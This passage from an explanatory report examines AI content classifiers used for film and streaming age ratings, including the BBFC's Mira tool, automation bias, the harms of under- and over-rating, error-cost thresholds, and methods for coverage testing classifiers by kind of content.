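The next table applies the formula to the hypothetical classifier from earlier, which flagged 95% of familiar scenes and 40% of unfamiliar ones. It assumes that an officer notices 90% of sensitive scenes in any style without the tool, and confirms 98% of the tool's correct flags when using it.

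| How the officer works | Familiar scenes found | Unfamiliar scenes found |
|---|---|---|
| Watches everything, without the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Watches only flagged scenes | 93% | 39% |
| Watches everything, with flags | 98% | 93% |
| Watches everything, with flags, but less attentively between them | 96% | 75% |

When scenes resemble the tool's training data, reviewers who watch only the scenes it flags do better than reviewers who watch everything without it, and they take far less time. A trial on ordinary live-action drama could therefore favour reviewing only flagged scenes, even though this method would miss most sensitive scenes in an unfamiliar style.

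An officer who watches only the flagged scenes may still notice that the tool has missed something. If a series is rated 18 in several other countries and the tool finds nothing stronger than mild violence, a careful officer would probably watch more of it. Officers don't have this warning for a new title that hasn't been rated elsewhere.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. It matters even if officers watch every minute. An officer who sees that the tool has found nothing in the next twenty minutes may watch them less closely, and one who sees a scene labelled "moderate" may accept that label when they would otherwise have called the scene strong.

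The last row of the table shows the possible effect of the first of these, with the officer noticing only 60% of the sensitive scenes between flags instead of 90%. The officer and the tool together still find more of the familiar scenes than the officer would alone, but they find only 75% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 90% for the officer alone. With these figures, the tool helps with unfamiliar scenes only if the officer still notices at least 85% of the sensitive scenes it leaves unflagged.

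The 60% is an assumption, and the BBFC has published no measurement of automation bias among its officers. It could measure this by having officers watch a random half of a set of titles with the flags and the other half without, then comparing what they find in the scenes the tool didn't flag. The test would need to include some unfamiliar styles, because the tool misses so few sensitive scenes in familiar material that a loss of attention would hardly affect the result.

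Too many false alarms can cause the opposite problem by making officers more likely to reject correct flags, which lowers *a* in the formula. In the children's catalogue described earlier, precision was 15%, so an officer would reject about 17 of every 20 flags. After a few hours of this, it would be easy to reject a correct one.

Officers may best guard against both problems by watching the title and recording their own tags before they see the tool's labels. They could then use its flags as a second check. This would keep most of the tool's benefit for accuracy but save little viewing time, and saving time was a major reason for building it.

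### The BBFC's case for the method

When the BBFC announced a grant for Mira, its AI compliance tool, it said the tool would reduce human error and bias by "spotting details the human eye could miss", while people kept oversight of the decisions. This is plausible, because an officer in the sixth hour of viewing may look away at the wrong moment, whereas a program processes every episode the same way.

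The BBFC hasn't published an error rate for its officers, so nobody can yet compare their accuracy with the tool's. The comparison should also account for how the errors are distributed. A tired officer's lapses are fairly scattered. If ten episodes of a series each have one strong scene and the officer misses one in ten, the other nine episodes will probably still get the right rating, and the mismatch may prompt the officer to check the tenth. A tool that can't recognise the series' drawing style may miss the scene in all ten. A second viewer also helps to catch lapses, while running the same tool again finds nothing new. Two people who each miss 10% of scenes independently will both miss only 1%.

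The BBFC's strongest argument is about volume. UK law doesn't require streaming services to carry BBFC ratings, and a service that had to wait for officers to watch everything might rate its own catalogue by some other standard. If that was the realistic alternative for HBO Max, families may have been better off with the BBFC's method even if officers watched only the flagged scenes. But in April David Austin, the BBFC's chief executive, made the stronger claim that the tool had allowed the work to proceed "without any compromise to our rigorous standards". To support that, the BBFC would have to compare the new ratings with those officers give after watching the same titles in full.

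### Mira and the missing results

The £988,856 Mira grant came from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which pays for regulators to try new methods. (The UK government's *Government cuts red tape to revolutionise public services with cutting-edge tech* gives the sum as £988,852.) The BBFC planned to spend twelve months turning Mira from a proof of concept into a product that other companies could use online. Mira records the strength and timing of each issue without reference to any one country's rules, so a rating tool such as CLEARD could in principle use its output.

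DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 4* (2025) required the project to end by 30 September 2026. A week after that date, the BBFC had published neither the outcome nor any error rates for Mira. The UK government's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3 evaluation report and case studies* (May 2026) covers projects funded in 2022. At that pace, an independent evaluation of Mira's round might not appear until around 2029.

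It isn't clear whether the BBFC used Mira for HBO Max. The grant announcement doesn't mention HBO Max, and the April announcement doesn't name the tool. In a later statement, the BBFC described an agreement with HBO Max to "develop and deploy" a bespoke tool, which may mean it built a separate version. If the tool was Mira, the officers' review mattered even more, because the BBFC was using Mira on a real catalogue while the grant project was still making it ready for users.

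The BBFC may already hold figures that would answer much of this. The most useful would be the number of times an officer added an issue the tool hadn't flagged, and how much unflagged material officers watched. Suppose they watched 10% of it, chosen at random, and found 12 missed issues. The tool would then have missed about 120 in the whole catalogue, plus any the officers overlooked. If they watched none of it, the count would be zero however many issues the tool had missed.

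HBO Max's own staff may soon review the flagged scenes. The BBFC describes the current agreement as a first step towards self-rating, in which HBO Max would produce its own BBFC ratings and content advice for future releases. Under a similar arrangement with Prime Video, the BBFC trains the company's staff and audits their decisions. The BBFC hasn't said whether HBO Max's staff will use the AI tool. If they do, an audit that checks only flagged scenes would miss any scene the tool should have flagged but didn't, just as the original review would.

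## What wrong ratings do to audiences

Suppose an animated film contains a stabbing that should make it a 12, but the classifier misses the scene and the film gets a PG. If a parent has limited a nine-year-old's profile to PG, the parental filter allows the film because of its label, and the recommendation system can then suggest it. The parent glances at the PG rating and lets the child watch.

This looks like several safeguards failing at once, but all of them relied on the same label.

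The parent may also have no reason to doubt the label. The BBFC reports that parents who don't know anime often assume it is child-friendly, so a mistaken PG would confirm that assumption.

### How far parents rely on ratings

In autumn 2025, OnePoll surveyed 2,000 British parents for the BBFC, all of whom had children aged 3 to 16 and subscribed to a streaming service. Of these parents, 98% said they check age ratings when choosing something for their children, but only 44% said they always do. The results are similar in the United States, where PSB Insights questioned 1,502 parents for the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026). There, 96% said they look up a film's rating and 83% called the ratings accurate. Both sponsors issue the ratings in question, and parents may overstate how careful they are, so the true figures could be lower.

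More than half of the British parents check only some of the time. When they don't, a filter is the only barrier, and many families don't have one. In Ofcom's *Cross Platform Media Tracker 2024*, a survey by the UK communications regulator, 59% of parents said they use parental controls on TV services, but only 38% use locks with guidance labels for on-demand programmes. About a third of teenagers had given a false age to watch something on demand. Ofcom's *Audience protection measures in practice* (2025) judged the services' protections broadly adequate, but noted that parental controls and PINs don't always work consistently across devices. According to the BBFC's *Children as young as six regularly making their own decisions*, some children choose what to watch without a parent's help from the age of six.

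A wrong rating mainly affects families who follow ratings. Other families would have watched the film whatever its rating, so some children see unsuitable films even when the rating is right.

### Counting wrongful exposures

The expected number of times that someone too young watches an under-rated title is:

E = V × u × c

V is the number of views, u is the share of those views that go to under-rated titles, and c is the share of those titles' viewers who are younger than the correct age.

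Suppose a service gets 10 million views a month of titles whose rating depends on one scene. As in the earlier example, the chance of under-rating is 5% for familiar styles and 60% for unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliar styles get 5% of the views. Suppose the unfamiliar titles are mostly cartoons, so 40% of their viewers are younger than the correct age rating, compared with 10% for the rest.

| Style | Views | Under-rated | Viewers below the correct age | Wrongful exposures |
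|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500,000 | 5% | 10% | 47,500 |
| Unfamiliar | 500,000 | 60% | 40% | 120,000 |

Unfamiliar titles get 5% of the views but account for 72% of the wrongful exposures, because the classifier is least accurate on the titles whose audiences include the largest share of children. A service that multiplied its overall averages (7.75% under-rated, 11.5% too young) would estimate about 89,000 exposures, little more than half the actual 167,500.

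The formula counts views, so a child who watches a film ten times counts ten times. It also includes children who would have watched even with a correct rating. If a correct rating would have prevented half of the exposures, the error caused about 84,000 of them. The monthly total could also vary a great deal, since a single under-rated cartoon with a million views would add 400,000 exposures.

### What is known about the harm

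Fear is the harm most directly relevant to age ratings, since the BBFC defines its two lowest categories partly by whether a film would unsettle a young child. In *The impact of “scary” TV and film on children's internalizing emotions*, Pearce and Field (2016) combined the existing studies of fear, anxiety, sadness and sleep problems. They found a correlation of 0.18 between these problems and scary television and film, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between children. Children under ten were more susceptible. Whether the material was violent made no significant difference.

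Although the average effect is small, *Scary TV's impact on kids is overstated, say psychologists* (Hakner, 2015) reports the researchers' view that most children are fairly resilient but a small minority react extremely. Field suspected that anxious children are more vulnerable, though he said this needed more research. A small minority can still be many children when a film has a large audience. If one in a hundred of the 167,500 exposures in the example caused a severe reaction, there would be about 1,700 severe reactions every month.

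In a BBFC survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, which Advanced Television summarised in October 2025, 45% said they had watched a film or series that negatively affected their mental wellbeing. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the distress the film or series caused. According to the BBFC's *Over two in five young people say film or TV has negatively*, 70% felt that knowing about the content in advance would have lessened the effect. If a system uses the same tags for the rating and the content advice, neither will account for a scene it misses.

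The evidence on violence and aggression is much more disputed. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression in children* (2006), a meta-analysis covering television, films, games, music and comics, found modest overall effects. Short-term effects were larger in adults, and long-term effects in children. The proposed explanation is that violent scenes activate ideas about aggression that adults already have, whereas children learn new ones by watching. *The effect of media violence on aggression* (Kim, 2024) reviewed newer studies with 107,803 participants in total and found an association between media violence and aggression in every age group.

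Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, reached the opposite conclusion about violent video games. They combined 28 samples of young people followed over time, about 21,000 in total, and found a correlation of only 0.059 between violent game play and aggression. In studies that used more of the best research practices, such as standardised measures of aggression and analysis plans registered in advance, the correlation was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effects didn't vary with age and were slightly smaller in studies with longer follow-up, which is hard to reconcile with harm that builds up over the years.

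Part of this dispute is about how large an effect has to be to matter. An earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.078 and concluded that the link was meaningful. Drummond and colleagues had decided in advance that anything below 0.10 was too small to matter in practice. But one of their peer reviewers argued for a cut-off of about 0.04, and another for about 0.2.

Causation is also uncertain, because aggressive children may prefer violent games. A study therefore has to account for how aggressive each child was at the start. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger correlation of 0.16 between gaming and later aggression. But only about a fifth of the effect sizes in the review were adjusted for the child's initial aggression, and the review covered gaming in general rather than violent content, so it is weak evidence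 about the effect of violent scenes.

Games also differ from films because the player commits the violence. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* is more relevant to age ratings. It compared parents' reports of what their preschool children watched with the children's own reports of their behavior 11 years later. Boys who had seen violent content reported more physical aggression. This is consistent with long-term harm, but parents who let a four-year-old watch violent television may differ in other ways that the study couldn't fully measure.

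Research on sexual material mostly concerns pornography, which is far more explicit than the scenes a film classifier might miss. Of the 19 studies in the review *Exposure to Pornography and Adolescent Sexual Behavior*, 11 surveyed young people only once, so they can't show whether the pornography or the behaviour came first. Selection is also a problem, since *Exposure to Sexually Explicit Materials and Feelings after Exposure among Adolescents* found that in all nine European countries studied, adolescents with more emotional problems were more likely to have seen such material.

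Lin, Liu and Yi (2020), in *Exposure to sexually explicit media in early adolescence*, followed Taiwanese pupils from about age 13 and found that early exposure was related to risky sexual behaviour in early adulthood. They tried to deal with selection by using an instrumental variable, something that affects how much explicit material a teenager sees and influences later behaviour only through that exposure. The result depends on this last assumption, which the data can't fully verify.

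This research supports taking under-rating seriously for young children, mainly because under-rated material can frighten them. It is too uncertain to estimate from 167,500 exposures how many children would become aggressive. But a rating body doesn't have to prove lasting harm to justify accurate labels, because a parent who relies on a mistaken PG also loses the chance to decide what their child watches.

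### Two investigations from 2026

In March 2026, Mother Jones and The 74, a non-profit education news organisation, reported on AI-generated YouTube videos for toddlers. One, a song about riding in a car, had almost 50,000 plays in five months. It shows children in the front of a moving car without seatbelts, then walking in the road with cars behind them. Other videos show a baby swallowing whole grapes, which are a choking hazard, or eating honey, which can cause infant botulism. The channel that posted the car song had released more than 10,000 videos in seven months, compared with about 3,900 from *Sesame Street* in 20 years.

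A classifier for violence or nudity could correctly find nothing in these videos, much as it could with the Elsagate cartoons. The BBFC would consider dangerous behaviour, but a platform without that category won't look for it. YouTube's disclosure rule may also contribute, because it covers only AI-generated video that "seems realistic" and so exempts most cartoons. The reporters found that none of the videos they reviewed were on YouTube Kids, the separate app with curated content, so many children may have been using a part of YouTube that isn't designed for them. After the reporters' enquiries, YouTube took action against at least seven channels.

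In a more direct test of YouTube's protections, NDTV (2026) reporters spent three days in October looking for AI-generated songs in Hindi, Bhojpuri and Punjabi that describe sexual acts in graphic detail. They used YouTube without logging in, then with two supervised child accounts, one set to content for ages nine and over and the other to 16 and over. YouTube showed explicit songs on both accounts. None of the songs they documented had an age restriction, and one had more than 3.2 million views. If 2% of those views came from children, that song alone would account for more than 64,000 wrongful exposures.

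The account for nine-year-olds blocked the search "adult songs" but returned explicit results for "18+ songs" and "non-veg songs" ("non-veg" is Indian slang for smutty). This suggests YouTube was filtering some search phrases without restricting the songs themselves. The reporters deliberately searched for explicit material on that account, which most nine-year-olds wouldn't do. But YouTube also offered them playlists of more than 50 similar songs, and most of the songs they found while logged out came from recommendations.

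NDTV's test shows that the songs got through, but not why. A classifier may have had no AI-generated Bhojpuri lyrics in its training data. A lawyer NDTV interviewed said that platforms have trouble identifying problematic keywords in regional languages, so the cause could be an incomplete word list rather than a learned model. Most of the channels were a few months old, and one had uploaded 153 songs in 30 days, so YouTube may not have checked everything. A classifier may also have given the songs high scores that fell just below a threshold set to avoid false alarms.

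YouTube could find the cause by comparing the classifier's scores for these Bhojpuri songs with its scores for equally explicit songs in English. If only the Bhojpuri songs scored low, that would point to unfamiliar content. If both groups scored high, the threshold or the rule would be the more likely cause. If the Bhojpuri songs had no scores, the classifier never checked them.

### What over-rating costs

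A rating that is too high also does harm. Suppose a documentary about sexual health should be rated 12 but is rated 18. If 200,000 people would have watched it with the right rating, and 30% of them are aged 12 to 17, 60,000 young people lose access to information meant partly for them. The service has no record of these missed viewers, although it can count the children who watched a film whose rating was too low.

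The best-documented cases come from social media, where platforms often remove or hide material instead of rating it. In October 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because some photographs showed nipples, although the rules allowed nudity for that purpose. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the parent company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in January 2021.

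In 2016, Facebook deleted a famous news photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam in 1972, which the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* had posted. Facebook restored it after protests because of its historical importance. A more accurate nudity detector wouldn't have prevented the deletion, since the girl is naked. Facebook's mistake was to apply a rule about nudity without considering why the picture matters, and the same approach could put an age restriction on a painting or a war report.

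Over-rating can also affect some groups more than others. In 2017, LGBTQ video makers complained that YouTube's Restricted Mode, an optional filter that schools and families use, was hiding harmless videos about their lives. YouTube then fixed what it called an engineering problem, which it said made 12 million more videos available in the mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content. A classifier could cause the same harm through a shortcut, such as treating the word "gay" as a sign of sexual content.

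Parents complain much less about over-rating than about under-rating. In the Motion Picture Association survey, 220 parents had seen a film in the past year that they thought had the wrong rating. Of these, 72% said a rating was too soft and 12% said one was too harsh. But the question covered only films the parents had seen. A parent who avoids a film because of an unnecessary R will probably never discover the mistake, so the survey is likely to understate over-rating.

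Too many high ratings can also make parents stop trusting the labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 children's titles need a 12 rating. A tool gives that rating to 18 of them, but also to 98 of the other 980, so only about 16% of its 12 ratings are correct. Parents who try a few of these titles will find most of them harmless. They may then start ignoring the label, and their children would see the 18 titles that aren't harmless. The Motion Picture Association and BBFC surveys measured trust in existing ratings, so they don't show how quickly parents would lose confidence in a tool like this.

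### Unequal costs and the threshold

A threshold should reflect the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a scene is sensitive, C_m the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of leaving the scene unflagged is p × C_m, and the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × C_f. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as costly, it is 0.1.

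This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which they often aren't. It is safer to use measured errors. For N scenes, with prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the total expected cost at a given threshold is:

N × [π(1 − r)C_m + (1 − π)f × C_f]

The next table applies this to the hypothetical classifier introduced at the start, which was tested on 100 violent clips and 900 harmless ones. A false alarm has a weight of 1.

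| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 150 | 155 | 175 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 140 | 240 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 8 | 53 | 233 | 458 |

Of these three thresholds, 0.8 causes the least total harm if a miss is less than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 0.3 causes the least if a miss is more than about 7.3 times as harmful. The 0.5 threshold, which had the best F1, is best only between those ratios.

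The best threshold also depends on the catalogue. If only 10 of every 1,000 clips are violent, there are fewer misses to prevent, and a miss would have to do about 81 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify a threshold of 0.3. That ratio may be reasonable for a children's catalogue, because a miss does more harm when more children see it. If 60% of a cartoon's viewers are below the correct age, compared with 2% of a documentary's, a missed scene in the cartoon reaches 30 times as many underage viewers for the same number of views.

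A false alarm does little harm if it only sends a 30-second clip to an officer, who can check it in half a minute, but one that automatically raises the rating may keep thousands of people from a film. A system that both refers clips for review and changes ratings should therefore use a low threshold for review and a higher one for changing the rating. Thresholds should probably also differ between content issues. In the Motion Picture Association survey, 89% of parents thought sexual assault was inappropriate in a PG film, but only 45% thought cartoon violence was.

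Research can't settle these ratios, partly because the size of the harm is disputed and partly because setting them means weighing a frightened child against a teenager who can't see a health documentary. A rating body should choose them openly and publish them, instead of leaving them implicit in a threshold that an engineer picked for its F1 score.

Even a well-chosen ratio does little to protect audiences when the score is wrong. The animated stabbing in the earlier example scored only 0.018 for violence. Under the first formula, the system would flag it only if a miss counted as about 55 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold that low would also flag a great many harmless scenes.

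## Coverage testing by kind of content

Coverage testing means checking which kinds of content a test set contains and measuring a classifier's errors on each kind separately. A service can do this before release to find the kinds of scene that the classifier scores far too low.

### Listing the kinds of content

The team first lists the attributes that could change how a scene looks or sounds, or how a rater would judge it. A streaming service might start with these six:

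| Attribute | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Live action, anime, other drawn animation, computer animation, stop-motion | 5 |
| Period | Before 1970, 1970–1999, 2000 onwards | 3 |
| Culture and language | English, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Spanish, other | 6 |
| Camera viewpoint | Observer, first person | 2 |
| Content issue | Violence, threat and horror, sex and nudity, dangerous behaviour | 4 |
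| Strength | Mild, moderate, strong | 3 |

A content cell is one combination of these values. If the team combines only medium, content issue and strength, it gets 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cells, one of which is strong violence in anime. The team should still record the other three attributes for each scene so it can sort errors by them later.

People then label each test scene's attributes, and the team counts the scenes in each cell. A few cells will probably hold most of the test set while many are empty. The team has to search for scenes to fill the empty cells, since more random sampling would mostly add to the full ones. It then runs the classifier and reports recall for each cell. The test set also needs harmless scenes in every medium, because false alarms, like misses, can be concentrated in one medium.

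The team should count the training set the same way to find cells that both sets lack. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes ways to measure which combinations one collection has and another lacks. For example, if a catalogue contains 50 of the 60 cells and the training set has no examples of 10 of those 50, it lacks 20% of the kinds of content the classifier will have to label.

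Reporting gaps in the broadest terms that are true makes them easier to understand. If the test set has no first-person anime, a single entry for first-person anime is clearer than twelve entries, one for each combination of issue and strength.

### Anime in a mostly live-action test set

Anime made up 40% of the BBFC's home-video submissions in 2025, but a test set drawn from a general film collection might contain very little. Suppose a team tests a classifier on 1,000 scenes of strong violence from such a collection, with these invented results:

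| Medium | Scenes in the test | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live action | 960 | 912 | 48 | 95% |
| Anime | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Other animation | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 94% |

For a catalogue with a different mix, the team has to weight the recall for each medium by that medium's share of the violent scenes. If the shares are 55% live action, 40% anime and 5% other animation, recall is:

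0.55 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% + 0.05 × 80% = 80%

The classifier would miss about 198 of every 1,000 violent scenes in this catalogue, not 60, and 160 of those would be anime.

The shares are uncertain too. BBFC (2025) reports that specialist anime distributors supplied about 24.5% of the minutes its officers viewed for home-video classification between January and November 2025, up from 10% in 2020. With 24% anime and 71% live action, recall would be about 86%. Neither of the BBFC's figures is quite right for this calculation, which depends on anime's share of violent scenes, because they measure its share of submissions and minutes.

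A bigger problem is that the test had only 20 anime scenes. The classifier flagged 12 of them, which is consistent with a true recall on anime of about 36% to 81%. Its recall on the catalogue that is 40% anime could therefore be anywhere from 71% to 89%.

The team therefore needs more anime, but a random selection won't supply much strong violence, because the BBFC gave two-thirds of the anime it classified a rating between U and 12. Osmond's *BBFC Reports On Age Ratings For Anime* names three recent cinema releases rated 15 for strong violence: *Chainsaw Man – The Movie: Reze Arc*, *Demon Slayer: Kimetsu no Yaiba Infinity Castle* and *Jujutsu Kaisen: Execution*. All three are new action films from popular franchises. A cell filled with films like these would show little about how the classifier handles a hand-drawn film from 1988, so the team should record each film's period.

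Sexual content in anime needs finer attributes than "sex and nudity". The BBFC's research, which combined ten focus groups with a survey of 2,001 people, found that 81% thought sexual scenes in anime had as much impact as those in live action. When a scene was on the border between two ratings, 86% thought abuse by an authority figure such as a teacher should count against it, and 82% said the same of characters who seem to be children. A scene can have either feature without nudity, so a classifier could find all the explicit nudity in anime and still miss scenes that raise the rating. The team should therefore test sexualised scenes with and without nudity separately.

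Research like this also helps with the choice of attributes, since raters and audiences know better than engineers what changes a rating.

### How many scenes each cell needs

Suppose the classifier's true miss rate in a cell is p, and the team tests it on n independent scenes that it should flag. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a result with no misses is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which the chance of such a result is only 5%:

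(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Scenes tested, with no misses | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The team therefore needs about 300 sensitive scenes per cell, or 18,000 for 60 cells, to show that the miss rate is below 1%. Harmless scenes don't count towards this total, because a classifier can't miss them. If the classifier misses one scene in a cell, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 475 scenes there to keep the bound below 1%.

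This is a demanding test. A classifier that misses one scene in 1,000 has a 26% chance of at least one miss among 300 scenes, and it would almost certainly miss at least one among the 18,000 scenes in all 60 cells. Cells can also pass by luck. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about three cells would still show no misses. A team that retests only the cells with misses until they show none will overestimate its classifier. A more sensible test would use more scenes and allow a few misses, with the pass mark fixed in advance.

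The calculation also assumes that the scenes are independent, which scenes from the same film are not. A common correction divides the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scenes per film and ρ is the correlation between results within a film. If 300 scenes come from ten films and ρ is 0.2, they are equivalent to only about 44 independent scenes, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 7%.

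Taking one scene from each of 300 titles avoids this, but there may not be enough titles. The BBFC received 4,373 submissions for DVD and Blu-ray in 2025. If 40% were anime and a third of those got a 15 or 18, that would be about 580 submissions, and several may belong to the same series. Even a national regulator might therefore need more than a year's submissions to fill the cells for strong violence and strong sexual content in anime.

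The viewing time depends mostly on how hard the scenes are to find. Watching 18,000 clips of 30 seconds takes 150 hours. But if only one clip in 100 contains a scene the test needs, finding 18,000 of them means watching 1.8 million clips, which takes 15,000 hours. The BBFC could avoid most of this work because its officers already record when each issue occurs. A team without such records could settle for 100 scenes per cell and an upper bound of 3%, then add scenes to the cells with the most child viewers.

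### Pairs of attributes instead of full combinations

The 60 cells leave out period, language and viewpoint. Combining all six attributes gives 2,160 cells, but some can't realistically be filled. Removing the 144 for computer-animated scenes made before 1970, for example, leaves 2,016. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) removes invalid combinations in the same way in a small example, leaving 34 of 36. At 300 scenes per cell, the test set would need 604,800 scenes. A seventh attribute with four values would raise that to about 2.4 million.

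Software engineers have a standard way to reduce such numbers, which is to test every pair of values instead of every full combination. A set of tests that includes every pair is called a two-way covering array, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. With three attributes of two values each, there are eight full combinations, but four scenes are enough to include every pair:

| Scene | Medium | Viewpoint | Language |
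|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live action | Observer | English |
| 2 | Live action | First person | Japanese |
| 3 | Anime | Observer | Japanese |
| 4 | Anime | First person | English |

Anime appears with both viewpoints and both languages, and so does live action. First person also appears in both languages. But no scene is first-person anime in Japanese, so a classifier that fails only on that combination would pass. Three-way coverage includes every combination of three values and would catch this failure, but here it requires all eight scenes.

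Teams can also measure what share of the possible pairs of attribute values an existing test set covers. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, four attributes with two values each have 24 possible pairs, and the test set contains 19 of them, or 79%. The list of the five missing pairs is more useful than the percentage, because the team can use it to decide what to look for.

For the six attributes above, leaving out computer animation before 1970, the requirements grow as follows:

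| What the test must include | Number of combinations | Minimum scenes to include each once | Minimum scenes for 300 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 214 | At least 30 | At least 9,000 |
| Every three-way combination | 1,030 | At least 120 | At least 36,000 |
| Every full combination | 2,016 | 2,016 | 604,800 |

Pairwise coverage needs far fewer scenes because each scene covers 15 pairs at once. The minimum is 30 scenes because each of the six languages must appear with each of the five media, and these two attributes have the most values. A seventh attribute with four values wouldn't change that minimum, although the actual number of scenes could rise a little.

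Whether testing pairs of parameters is enough depends on how classifiers fail. Kuhn and colleagues report that most faults in ordinary software involve only one or two parameters. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network. Wan and Wang (2026) checked it in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about photographs. They altered 1,500 photograph-question pairs, using five kinds of image change, such as blur, and five kinds of text change, such as typing errors. Each kind of change had four strengths, giving 400 combinations of image and text changes for each photograph-question pair.

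Two versions of the Qwen model failed at least one combination of changes on 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under each change alone. With only 25 tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of these questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and ordering tests by where other models had failed found about 80%.

This suggests that a film service should first test the combinations that its previous classifier got wrong, then use pairwise coverage to look for unknown problems. It shouldn't test only the most extreme styles, since 11% to 14% of the questions that passed under all 25 of the strongest combinations still failed under another. These percentages may not apply to film, because blur and typing errors are quite different from a change of drawing style.

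Tests can also combine content issues. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes LV-CIT, a method for testing classifiers that give one image several labels. It tests combinations of labels as well as each label alone. A classifier that recognises nudity and violence separately may still miss one of them when both appear in the same scene.

### Functional tests

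Functional tests use examples written or chosen to check whether a classifier can make a particular distinction, such as between a stabbing and surgery. Sorting scenes by where they come from doesn't show whether it can.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for hate speech detectors after reviewing research and interviewing people from civil society groups. The tests revealed critical weaknesses in two commercial models and in research models that were close to the best at the time.

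Many functional tests depend on contrast. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a detector should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it shouldn't. A detector that reacts to the word "hate" gets the first right and the second wrong. Tests for a film classifier could use the same method:

| Ability to test | Should flag as violence | Should not flag |
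|---|---|---|
| Telling injury from the colour red | A bleeding wound | Spilled tomato sauce |
| Telling an attack from medical care | A stabbing | A surgeon's incision |
| Recognising violence without blood | A strangling | A hug from behind |
| Telling a threat from a weapon on display | A gun held to someone's head | A gun in a museum case |

Each contrast should appear in several media, because a classifier may label live-action wounds correctly but mislabel drawn ones. The tests may also need to change for each culture. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 27 tests for most of its ten languages but 25 for Mandarin. It leaves out the original tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent for them. A translated test could miss a gesture that is obscene in one country and harmless in another.

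Failing a functional test is more informative than passing one. If a classifier wrongly flags nine museum guns out of ten, it has a clear problem. If it gets all ten right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 26%. The simple examples invented for a test may also be easier than scenes in real films.

### Changing the style but not the content

To test whether drawing style itself causes the misses, the team can redraw live-action scenes as animation and ask a person to confirm that the same things still happen. Qu and colleagues used controlled edits of this kind with their oil paintings.

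Suppose a team redraws 200 violent live-action scenes. The classifier flags both versions of 170 scenes, only the original of 20, only the redrawn version of 4, and neither version of 6. Recall falls from 95% on the originals to 87% on the redrawn versions. The 20 scenes flagged only in live action are the most useful, because each gives the engineers two clips of the same events with different labels.

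The person's check matters because an editing program might remove a wound along with the skin texture. Wan and Wang checked 300 of their altered questions and found that all of them kept their meaning. By the 3/n rule, the true share with a changed meaning is probably below 1%. They report a slightly more cautious limit of 1.3%, using the Wilson interval.

The test needs real anime, even if it also includes controlled edits. A live-action scene redrawn as anime keeps the original's camera angles and timing, while anime often shows violence through still frames, speed lines or a cut to a shadow. A classifier might label the redrawn scenes correctly and still miss violence shown in these ways.

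### Grouping the errors automatically

A team can also find new cells by clustering the misclassified scenes, as Qu and colleagues did, and looking at what each group has in common. It might find, for example, that many missed scenes are set underwater, though nobody had listed this as an attribute.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested whether such groups reflect real weaknesses. The researchers trained a network further on 85% of each of the ten largest groups of photographs it had mislabelled, one group at a time. Its accuracy on the rest of that group rose from zero to an average of 67%, compared with 28% on the other groups. A second network had similar results. The errors in each group therefore seem to share a cause that is mostly absent from the other groups. This suggests that adding underwater fights to a film service's training data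 would help much more with underwater fights than with anime.

The method can find a group only if the test set contains enough correctly labeled examples of it. For instance, it would not have revealed a weakness on anime if the test set had contained no anime.

### Why neuron coverage is a poor substitute

Labelling thousands of scenes is expensive, so researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network instead. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

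neuron coverage = covered neurons ÷ all neurons

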